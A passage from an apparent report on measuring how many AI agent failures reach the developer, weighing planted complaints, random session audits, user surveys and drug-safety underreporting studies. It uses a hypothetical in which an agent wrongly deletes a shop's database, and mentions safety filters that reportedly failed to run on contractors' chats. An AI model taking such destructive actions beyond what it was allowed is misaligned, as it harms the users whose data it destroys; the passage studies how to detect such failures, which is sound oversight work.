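Similar tests could measure the route from customers to the developer. A product company could send 100 realistic complaints to its own support desk without warning the staff. If ten usable reports reached the model developer, the combined share for the last two steps in the calculation would be about 0.1, as in the invented case. The test would also reveal a channel that had stopped working. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An absence of alerts from those chats would not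 have been evidence that they were harmless, and a planted message could have exposed the gap within a day.

Planted complaints can't show how often users notice failures. To measure that, someone would have to put real mistakes into people's work, which would be unacceptable without their consent. Volunteers could try the agent on copies of their data, but they would probably check its work more carefully than usual, so the measured rate would be too high.

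### Auditing sessions and surveying users

Random audits don't depend on reports. An auditor picks sessions at random, gets permission from the customers, and checks what the agent changed. In the shop's case, as well as reading the log, the auditor would need to ask whether anything had stopped working and find out which database the tool had used.

If a perfect audit of n sessions finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate r is about 3 ÷ n. Matching the bound from 10 million sessions with no reports would take 20,000 audits. At two hours each, that is a year's work for about 20 people. Concentrating on risky sessions takes far less work. If only 1% of sessions let the agent delete a database, 200 clean audits of those sessions would provide as much assurance about wrongful deletions as the 10 million sessions with no reports.

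When audits find failures, the developer can estimate p directly by checking what fraction had already led to a usable report. This works only if the failure is fairly common, because if p is 0.002, auditors would have to find about 500 failures to expect even one that had led to a usable report. Smaller audits can still estimate individual steps in the reporting process, such as how often users noticed a failure before the auditor pointed it out.

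Surveys can reach more people at a lower cost. Suppose a developer works with product companies to ask 5,000 users about one randomly chosen session each, a month later. Ten of them describe a failure they noticed, which suggests about 20,000 noticed failures in 10 million sessions. If the developer received 80 usable reports from those sessions, then 0.4% of noticed failures reached it. If audits show that users notice half of all failures, p is about 0.002. With only ten failures in the survey, the true value of p could easily be half or twice that. People who had a bad experience may also be more likely to answer, which would make failures seem more common and p seem lower than it is.

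Medical researchers already make comparisons of this kind. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the side effects that an active study found per 10,000 doses used. To do the same for agents, researchers would need to know how much people use each model. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for total usage and usage by sector, and combine these figures with incident reports and surveys of the people affected.

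Any estimate of p will also go out of date. According to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, the reporting of side effects can change with a drug's novelty, media attention and new legal requirements, and nobody can separate their effects. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI safety cases for rarely treating safety cases as tools to use throughout a system's life. A developer that relies on having few or no reports would need to measure p again whenever the model, the products or the reporting routes change. If every product company began forwarding all its complaints, p in the invented case would rise fivefold, and the developer would receive five times as many reports from the same number of failures.
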